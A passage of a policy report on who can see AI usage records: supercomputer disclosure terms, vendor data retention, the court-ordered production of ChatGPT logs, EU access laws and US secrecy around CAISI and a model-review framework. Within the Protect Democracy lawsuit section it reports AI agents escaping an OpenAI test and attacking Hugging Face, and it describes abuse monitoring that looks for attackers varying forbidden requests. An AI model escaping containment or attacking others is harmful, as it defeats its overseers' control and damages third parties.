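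These conditions matter because of who is likely to use the facilities. For a policy brief on the AI Factories, the European think tank interface interviewed start-ups that make AI products for healthcare, defence and other heavily regulated markets. Such companies may have to protect patients' data or a government customer's secrets as well as their own.

Europe also plans AI gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. They would deploy AI models as well as train them, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). An operator that ran models for customers could hold records of real use, which an ordinary research supercomputer does not have. The European Commission has compared the gigafactories to a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding convention requires it to publish the results of its scientific work, but a facility that hosts commercial products would need to state separately which customer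 records, if any, researchers could study.

### California, Britain and the Genesis Mission

California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill that contained the CalCompute plan Frazier discussed, but SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, revived the idea. If the work is funded, a consortium must design the facility and submit a report by January 1, 2027 that covers how to choose users and projects. The consortium could recommend disclosure terms before the facility has users with existing arrangements to defend.

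President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for use with AI. The order requires the department to set policies on trade secrets, ownership and data access for outside partners. It does not specify which of a partner's inputs and outputs others could see, which depends on the policies and contracts written under the order.

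In 2023, the British government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national AI Research Resource. The promise covers computing time, which helps the institute run its own experiments. A right to read other users' files would need separate terms.

### What the written rules require

The table compares the routes whose published terms are the most detailed, along with the European industrial route.

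| Route | Who may use it | Price | What users must report or publish | What may stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC, non-proprietary | Institutions with an approved project | Normally free | Title, scope, listed data and a final report | Files not listed for delivery, though the government has rights in them |
| NERSC, proprietary | Institutions with an approved project | Full cost, unless a programme covers it | Title, scope, an agreed list of results and data, and a final report | Other trade secrets, if the user marks and removes them |
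| INCITE | Researchers and organisations of any nationality, including businesses | Results, or full cost for proprietary use | Regular progress reports; non-proprietary users publish results | Results of proprietary use; confidential inputs do not trigger the fee |
| NAIRR pilot | US researchers, public agencies, and small firms with federal grants | Free | Abstract, updates, final report and open results | Products that the team cannot release |
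| EuroHPC AI Factories, industrial | Companies | Free for small AI firms and start-ups | Playground has a final-report form | Depends on the access policy |

The American rules mainly require users to disclose a summary, plus whatever data the parties agree to list. This is enough for some purposes, such as learning which industries are testing loan agents, where a researcher could learn a good deal from titles and abstracts.

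A summary is much less useful for finding out whom an agent harms. Suppose the start-up tests its agent on 20,000 loan files and publishes an error rate of 2%, or 400 errors. If 1,000 of the files belong to self-employed applicants, their error rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%, because they might account for none of the errors or all of them. The researcher needs at least a breakdown by group, and needs the files themselves to check whether the start-up counted errors correctly.

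Laboratories could obtain more disclosure under the existing contracts, without a change in the law. A laboratory could insist that the "meaningful list" include errors broken down by type of applicant, along with sample outputs stripped of personal details. On the free route, it could also ask for test inputs by naming them in the appendix of data to be delivered. But the laboratory and the user have to agree on the list, and neither necessarily cares about AI risk. A start-up that disliked the request could rent computers from a private company instead.

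### Who may look at another user's files

The rules that admit risk researchers as users do not give them access to other users' records. The NAIRR pilot's first call favoured projects on testing AI systems and making them safer. A researcher could therefore have won computing time to test a loan agent, but she would have needed her own loan files or an owner willing to share some.

Under NERSC's proprietary agreement, the Department of Energy and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory may inspect all of a user's code, files and data. These inspections are for checking compliance with the security rules and the law, and the agreement does not create a programme for studying what they find.

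Government researchers are in a slightly better position than independent ones. The agreement forbids disclosing marked data to anyone outside the government and the laboratory's contractor, so a university researcher would need the company's consent to see it. That clause alone would not stop the department from showing a file to CAISI, which is also part of the government, but the agreement gives CAISI no right to ask for it.

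The government's unlimited rights in unmarked data on the free route would also let it share files with independent researchers. It would have to obtain or keep the files before users removed them, and deal with any personal information they contained. A facility could obtain files by making the deposit of selected test records a condition of free computing time, so that users knew what they were agreeing to before they applied.

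### How much use is private

None of the published percentages measures how much computing takes place under proprietary terms. At Argonne, INCITE gets 60% of the time, ALCC 30% and the laboratory's directors 10%. Martin lists proprietary projects under the directors' 10%, but that share also includes other work, such as preparing new projects. INCITE permits proprietary use as well, and NERSC has a proprietary contract for ALCC users. The proprietary share could therefore be above or below 10%.

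Europe caps industrial access at 30%. Companies may use less than that, and they can also apply through the science route. A policy EuroHPC approved in December 2023 had allowed up to 20% for an AI route aimed mainly at companies and public bodies, according to *Compute for Good*, a report on public computing. The two limits apply to different routes and machines, so the rise from 20% to 30% does not show that private use grew by half.

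The rules also do not show how much users disclose in practice. A company with free access might publish everything or only its best results, and a company that pays might release more than its contract requires. To find out, someone would have to compare each project's original description with its final report and publications.

The operators could begin disclosing more without exposing any trade secrets. NERSC's contracts already make the titles and scope of proprietary projects public, so it could list those projects with the computing time each used. Researchers would then know how much work took place under private terms and in which fields, and could ask the companies for more details.

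## How contracts, law and courts treat business users' records

Most businesses that use AI buy access to a model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than applying for time on a public supercomputer. Their contract with the vendor determines what the vendor stores and who may read it. Laws also limit what the business may share. Courts and regulators can sometimes obtain records that both companies would rather keep private.

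### What a business risks by disclosing

A bank's instructions to its AI loan agent may reveal how it decides whom to lend to, which competitors would like to know. Trade-secret law protects this information only while the bank guards it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires an owner to take "reasonable measures" to keep a secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A bank that let a research body publish its prompts could lose protection for any secrets in them.

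Trade-secret law does not stop the bank from showing the prompts to a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the bank would keep its protection if it did so. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong reason to refuse publication but a much weaker reason to refuse a private inspection, where the remaining risk is a leak.

The bank has less freedom with its customers' information. English banks owe their customers a duty of confidence under *Tournier v National Provincial* (1924), but may disclose information when the law compels it, when they have a duty to the public to do so, when their own interests require it or when the customer consents. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act generally requires a financial company to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before it shares their private information with unaffiliated companies.

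HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, gives researchers several routes to medical records. The patient can authorise disclosure, a review board can waive that requirement, or the hospital can remove the identifying details. Sharing records is harder for law firms, because if a lawyer shows confidential advice to an outsider, the client may lose the privilege that keeps it out of court. An opponent could then demand to see it.

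Germany's criminal code punishes lawyers, doctors and some other professionals who reveal clients' secrets without authority. *Claude Mythos*, a guide from the German technology vendor Gosign to one of Anthropic's most capable models, concludes that these professionals cannot use the model for client data because Anthropic requires prompts to be stored. No court has endorsed that interpretation, and the code does let professionals use outside service providers who have accepted a duty of secrecy. But a firm that hesitates to let its vendor store prompts is unlikely to be more willing to send them to a university.

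Disclosure can also supply evidence for a lawsuit. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results privileged if it corrects the likely violations it finds, but it loses the privilege if it discloses the results to the public. The privilege covers only information that the lender could not have taken from its loan files, such as how its staff treated invented applicants. A bank that tested its AI agent on invented applicants would therefore have a legal reason to withhold results that researchers would find very useful. The privilege would not protect the ordinary records of the agent's work.

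Some prompts contain source code, passwords or descriptions of weaknesses in a company's software, which an attacker could use immediately. A bank could usually remove such details from a loan file and leave it useful for research, but a study of how agents write software would lose some of the material it needs if they were removed.

Anthropic heard several of these concerns when it consulted more than 100 business customers about data storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that when an additional firm holds their data, businesses must notify their own customers and amend contracts. Many also operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so they want their own staff to review anything suspicious. These customers did not want to leave records even with a vendor they already paid and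 had a contract with, and their reasons would apply more strongly to an outside researcher.

The consultation included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, so it is good evidence that the reasons are real. However, it is poor evidence of how common each reason is, because Anthropic described it in a product announcement that omits the questions it asked and the number of customers who raised each point.

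### What the vendors keep

A business needs OpenAI's approval to get zero data retention, and the arrangement does not cover every service. According to OpenAI's documentation, even with zero data retention on, the company can store uploaded files and material from fine-tuning jobs (extra training of a model on the customer's data) and from a service for running agents until the customer deletes it.

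Anthropic's terms have a similar gap. Its *API and data retention* excludes the Managed Agents service from zero data retention unless the customer hosts the agents itself. If Anthropic hosts them, it keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. A bank could therefore have zero data retention for its chat assistant while Anthropic held complete transcripts of its AI loan agent's work. Whatever the customer's arrangement, Anthropic may also keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

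Who holds the records also depends on where the bank buys the model. Anthropic processes the data of customers who use its Claude models through Microsoft's Foundry service, and Amazon processes the data of those who use them through its Bedrock service. On Google Cloud, either Google or Anthropic processes the data, depending on which version the customer chose. Amazon's AWS documentation describes one setting that stores nothing and another that lets Amazon keep customers' data and share it with the model's developer. Some models are available only with sharing turned on.

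Google and Microsoft had broadly similar terms for their own AI services in 2025. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service could store prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, with human review of suspicious material, and approved customers could switch this off. Google's Vertex AI let eligible customers opt out of abuse logging, but kept prompts for 30 days if the customer connected the model to Google Search.

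When a model vendor keeps nothing, the company that built the application may still have a full record. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) describes how Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, replaces names and account numbers with placeholders before it sends a prompt to an outside model. Salesforce's agreements require the model vendor to erase the data after answering. But Salesforce can log the original prompt, the masked version and the answer in the customer's own storage, along with whether the employee accepted, changed or rejected the answer. A researcher studying the loan agent would want the record of employees' responses, because it shows how often officers catch mistakes.

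Shrivastava and Gupta relied on the companies' own literature and tested nothing. Their account of Microsoft's Copilot assistant needs particular care because they report that Microsoft discards chats at the end of a session but also describe Microsoft tools for setting retention policies. A researcher would have to ask each customer which settings it uses.

### Compulsory storage for the most capable models

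On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring all prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days. The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a widely available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. To use either model, businesses that had bought zero data retention had to give it up for at least part of their account. By late November the rule covered six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

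Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only when many requests are viewed together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each looks harmless or odd by itself, so software that checks one request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Spying and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions and accounts.

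Anthropic's staff could not open the stored records by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could read conversations that the safety software had flagged. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each review. These controls did not satisfy many businesses in regulated industries.

OpenAI took advantage of the discontent by announcing in August that it would keep zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert but does not see the prompts unless the customer shares them to appeal or to help an investigation.

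In September, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

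In late November, 30-day storage was still the default for all six models. Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero data retention for their internal applications on the Fable models, but not the Mythos models. The offer was to last only until the new system was ready, and Anthropic could withdraw it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal, but its headline overstates the change.

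The main arrangements now differ in where the records are and who can read them.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs are | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default terms for its API | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer | The customer; OpenAI's software scans them |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | OpenAI's software; staff only if the law requires it |
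| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its software flags them | OpenAI staff may review them |
| Anthropic, default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Software; approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer; Anthropic's software scans them |

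OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on a customer that previously had zero data retention if it gives written notice. It reserves Safety Retention for when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

None of these arrangements lets an independent researcher read the records. But the new systems may help researchers indirectly, because somebody must store the requests for a vendor to look for patterns across them. A bank with ordinary zero data retention might keep no logs, but if it moves to one of the new systems, it will have recent logs in its own storage. It could show some of them to a researcher without asking the vendor, as long as the researcher asked before the bank deleted them.

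The alerts may also be useful to researchers. OpenAI receives their categories and severity, so it could publish how many arise in banking or healthcare without revealing any prompts. Under Anthropic's system, the alerts go to individual customers, so a researcher might have to collect the figures from each one.

### What a court made OpenAI keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. The case, now combined with other copyright suits in a federal court in New York, led to the largest known transfer of AI usage records to outsiders. The news organisations in the case wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and how often it attributed invented statements to the newspaper, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

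In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversation records that it would normally have deleted, including chats users had deleted. According to OpenAI, the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to the API, except where customers used it with zero data retention. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

Whether OpenAI had to keep a bank's prompts therefore depended on the bank's contract. Under the default API terms, OpenAI had to keep prompts it would otherwise have deleted within 30 days, but if the bank had zero data retention, there was nothing to preserve. This gave any company worried about lawsuits, its own or its vendor's, a new reason to ask for zero data retention. OpenAI says it has since restored users' control over deletion.

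The parties then argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI describes these as consumer conversations drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. They include no conversations from Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers. The court had ordered OpenAI to preserve records from ChatGPT Team, since renamed ChatGPT Business, so OpenAI had to keep some small businesses' records that were then left out of the sample.

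In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to release only the conversations that mattered to the plaintiffs' claims. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) cites the news organisations' own estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200. OpenAI suggested finding them by searching for matching phrases. For the rest, the parties could have used software labels that described the conversations without showing them.

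Judge Wang rejected the proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that conversations with no copied articles could still matter because they were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Part of that defence concerns whether ChatGPT competes with the original works, and answering that requires a broad range of conversations.

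District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, lists the three safeguards he relied on: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. He could overturn the orders only if they were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and he found that they were neither, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The ruling does not mean that he considered full disclosure the best way to balance research needs, or even the plaintiffs' needs, against privacy.

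Judge Stein distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose telephone calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. A business such as a bank also sends its prompts voluntarily, so this part of his reasoning would give it little protection if its vendor had stored relevant prompts.

OpenAI removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it pointed out that a conversation about a trading strategy or someone's finances can still be private afterwards. This is its strongest argument, and it matters more for businesses than for most consumers. De-identification may protect a borrower reasonably well but leave the bank's lending criteria visible.

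### The newspaper's own conversations

OpenAI and Microsoft also asked for the records of a business user, the Times itself. The newspaper had built an internal tool, ChatExplorer, on OpenAI's API, and the defendants wanted the tool's logs to support their fair-use defence.

In September 2025, Judge Wang refused to order the New York Times to give OpenAI and Microsoft its internal AI chats. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft denied access to New York Times' internal AI chats* (2025) quotes her finding that the two companies had not shown "relevance or proportionality". According to SDNY Blog, she reasoned that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the copyrighted work. Reviewing and producing the logs would also have cost nearly $1 million and taken three months, as Mealey's reports in *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025).

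OpenAI complained of a double standard, because the Times could protect its reporters' conversations while millions of people with no part in the case could not protect theirs. The complaint has some merit as a matter of fairness, but Judge Wang did not decide that a business's prompts are immune. Both rulings applied the same test American courts use, which is whether the records are relevant to the dispute and whether the burden of producing them is proportionate.

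A bank accused of using a discriminatory loan agent would be in a much weaker position than the Times. The agent's inputs and outputs would be central to the claim, so a court would probably order the bank to produce at least some of them. The applicant's lawyers and experts would then see the records, under whatever restrictions the court imposed.

### Where the case stands

OpenAI complied with the order for the 20 million conversations. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

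In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. According to PayAuthors' summary of the filing, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI described the rates found by the publishers' experts as similarly tiny. OpenAI has a strong interest in a low number. If the filter worked, the rate should be higher in conversations from before it was introduced. The sample contains no business accounts, so the figure does not measure how often a company's own AI tools reproduce articles.

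The plaintiffs also dispute whether the surviving records are complete. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing, for two years, tools that could search them. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports that the penalties under discussion could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations.

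In early November the parties were still waiting for the court to rule on whether it could decide the main questions without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The lawsuit has given independent researchers a few figures from court filings but no access to the conversations. The plaintiffs' experts can study them only for the lawsuit, and even the brief with the count of 24 is public only in redacted form. A researcher who thought the expert had missed some copied passages could not check the conversations.

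Anthropic was more willing to hand over records in a similar case brought by music publishers led by Concord, and offered a sample of five million prompts and answers. The court there never had to weigh users' privacy against a company's objection, so OpenAI argued that the case was a poor precedent.

### Who else can demand records

A court can order disclosure only when somebody has sued. Researchers without a lawsuit would need either a regulator's help or a legal right of access, and the EU has versions of both.

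Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents and information from the developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. An academic could serve as an expert but could not publish confidential material afterwards.

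These powers concern the developer and its model. The Commission could ask a developer for stored usage records if it needed them to check whether the developer was obeying the Act, and an appointed expert might then see some business users' prompts. The two articles do not let the Commission demand the bank's own copy.

The Act will affect the bank more directly through its rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Once those rules take effect, the bank will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and cooperate with the authorities that supervise it. The logs may omit parts of the conversation, and the rules give independent researchers no right to read them. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

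Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what researchers want, because it lets approved researchers obtain non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator, which sends the company a formal request if it approves the application.

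The company then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant security weaknesses or endanger confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the purpose, and the regulator decides. A company cannot block access just by calling something a trade secret, so this objection is weaker than a bank's simple refusal.

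Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and the research must concern risks that those services pose to society in the EU. Designating a consumer chatbot would not give researchers a right to data from a bank's private loan agent that uses the same model through an API. Researchers might see business users' records where businesses use the designated service itself, for example to advertise or sell on a large platform.

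An auditor working under SB 315, the Illinois law on yearly audits of developers, might see businesses' prompts while checking how Anthropic controls access to stored prompts. The law does not make those prompts available to other researchers.

Bank supervisors have the most direct power over the loan files. In the United States, examiners can inspect a bank's records, including those of its AI agent, as part of ordinary supervision, without a lawsuit or the vendor's consent. Federal rules on confidential supervisory information restrict what the examiners and the bank may disclose about the inspection. A supervisor could therefore calculate the agent's error rate from complete files but publish only general remarks about the industry.

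## Cases of governments withholding on national-interest grounds

A government can withhold evidence about AI from researchers by keeping the records of its own AI use secret (the case Frazier described), stopping its own testing institute from publishing results, or limiting what companies show to foreign institutes. In 2026 the United States reportedly withheld both test results and unreleased models. The motive is similar, but these are not users' inputs and outputs, so withholding them does not directly confirm Frazier's prediction.

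### Records of the government's own use

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to sort classified satellite images and draft reports on them. The ministry has good reason to run the agent on a closed network rather than on the vendor's servers, so that only people with a security clearance and a need to see the material can read it. The vendor then receives none of the prompts, images or reports unless the ministry sends some back.

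Secrecy makes even ordinary faults hard to investigate. When the bank's loan agent misreads a payslip, the bank can remove the applicant's name and send the payslip to the vendor. But when the ministry's agent mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the image may be secret, and so may the fact that anyone was watching that place. The ministry might tell the vendor only that the model confuses some vehicles, and the vendor would have to reproduce the error with its own images. Staff with security clearances might be able to see the original image, but they could not describe it to an independent researcher.

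The vendor would also struggle to check whether the ministry obeyed its terms of use. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. A contract can forbid a customer to use a model for surveillance, but on a closed network the vendor would have to rely on the customer's word, a leak or a right of inspection negotiated in advance.

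That dispute was about what the department could do with the models rather than who could read its prompts, so it is only indirect evidence for Frazier's argument. However, RUSI argues that a company with this designation has little leverage to refuse the government's requests for access to its models. Such a company would have equally little leverage to ask the government for usage records on behalf of researchers.

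Outsiders may hear of military uses of AI that they cannot examine. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. A researcher would need the usage records to learn whether the models helped to choose targets or only summarised documents, and how often they were wrong.

Laws that make AI use more visible tend to exempt national security. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor runs them. If an army lends such a system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use. But police and border agencies will register most of their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

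In the United States, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. This requirement does not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, or AI that is part of a national security system. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Each entry describes what a system is for but includes no prompts or answers. Researchers can still use the inventory to identify which agency to ask.

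Some government users have to disclose their prompts. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked which podcasts he should appear on. That question did not involve national security, and a request for an intelligence agency's prompts would have been refused.

Frazier's prediction is therefore most likely to hold for defence and intelligence bodies. It is also hardest to test there, because these exemptions excuse them from disclosure before any researcher asks, so there are no refusals to count.

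### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's work was meant to be easier to share. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that when the Trump administration gave the centre its present mission in June 2025, it asked the centre for "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. CAISI could publish its findings and discuss them with other researchers.

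On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models for up to a month before release, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. The story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but did not address the instruction in her quoted statement.

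The Journal linked the halt to growing concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. Its sources also described a dispute over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Other officials resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that in May the Commerce Department took down an online announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, while the Journal's sources say the White House ordered its removal. National security may have been the main reason for the June halt, but on this evidence rivalry between officials and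 hostility to Anthropic could also have contributed.

The reported reason implied that the halt would be temporary. The administration says it completed the order's voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. That month members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. Officials could reply that they are still implementing the order, and in August one of them described talks with industry about "next steps", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the administration has not publicly given a date or condition for CAISI to resume publishing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the halt is still temporary.

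By November CAISI also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The head of its parent institute was serving as its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

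Critics of that arrangement fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes nonpartisan experts will fill such posts. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Transformer gives some support to that view, reporting that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models days before the government restricted them in June, but that its results apparently had little effect on the decision. Private reports could do more for safety than public ones if the White House reads only the private ones, but independent researchers could not check them.

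CAISI still publishes advice to developers, but its findings on how particular models behave remain private. On October 16, it joined the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take serious actions nobody asked for. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to report incidents and near misses to the government, and to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

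The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, Frazier's model, where a US agency publishes its crash-test data. CAISI's reports contained similar information about the capabilities and relative performance of AI models. They covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would not have included an error rate for the bank's loan agent, but they might have helped the bank choose a model harder for an attacker to manipulate.

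### The lawsuit over the review framework

The government has also withheld the framework itself. The executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the government could have exclusive access for up to 30 days. Selected "trusted partners" could then use the model before everyone else. The tests and thresholds for deciding which models count are classified. The framework was not classified when the administration finished it, according to The Next Web, but officials would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already commented on a draft.

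Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on August 7. On September 1 it sued Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The suit concerns the framework's text and legal basis, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a programme in which companies and the government share information about software vulnerabilities. The suit does not concern CAISI's unpublished assessments.

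Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that companies left out of the programmes cannot find out why, and that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen. It does not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The complaint also describes a harm to safety research. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Researchers working on defences cannot know whether the government tests for such attacks, so they may duplicate its work or contradict its requirements.

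On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. FOIA's numbered exemptions allow an agency to withhold records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government index that lists the exemptions claimed for each record.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal advice |
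| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal advice, including legal advice |
| 27 emails and a letter that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The national-security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. In August, however, a White House official told reporters that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" such material just because it was unclassified. The government may have classified the framework later, which American rules allow in some circumstances, or the official may have been mistaken. A judge could ask which explanation is correct, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

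Commercial and national secrecy overlap in the messages about trusted partners. The government says it derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists that it received for national-security purposes. A company could have chosen to publish its customer list, but that list is now part of a record that the government treats as a state secret. The earliest message predates the finished framework by more than a month, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the written rules.

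The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny describes a filing that month in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records, so the agreement may have covered what the agency would search for but not what it would release.

Even so, researchers have learned from the lawsuit how many records the government is withholding, their dates and lengths, and the reason for withholding each one. The government's index gives these details without revealing the records' contents. By contrast, when a bank refuses to share its loan files, an outsider may not know whether it kept any. The index lists no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either none exists or the search missed it. Protect Democracy can now ask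 the court to find out which.

### American models and British testers

Besides AISI's voluntary agreements with developers, Britain signed an agreement with the United States in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share research and model access. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

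That access depended on American policy as well as on the companies. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". As worded, the order covered British testers and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers rather than try to separate them by nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

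AISI did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release on September 1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had let similar American bodies test the model. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so not every American developer had denied the institute early access.

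The evidence for a wider restriction is weaker. Later in September, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. ITPro repeats Politico's report, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar account. Neither company had replied to ITPro before publication, so its article does not establish whether they complied.

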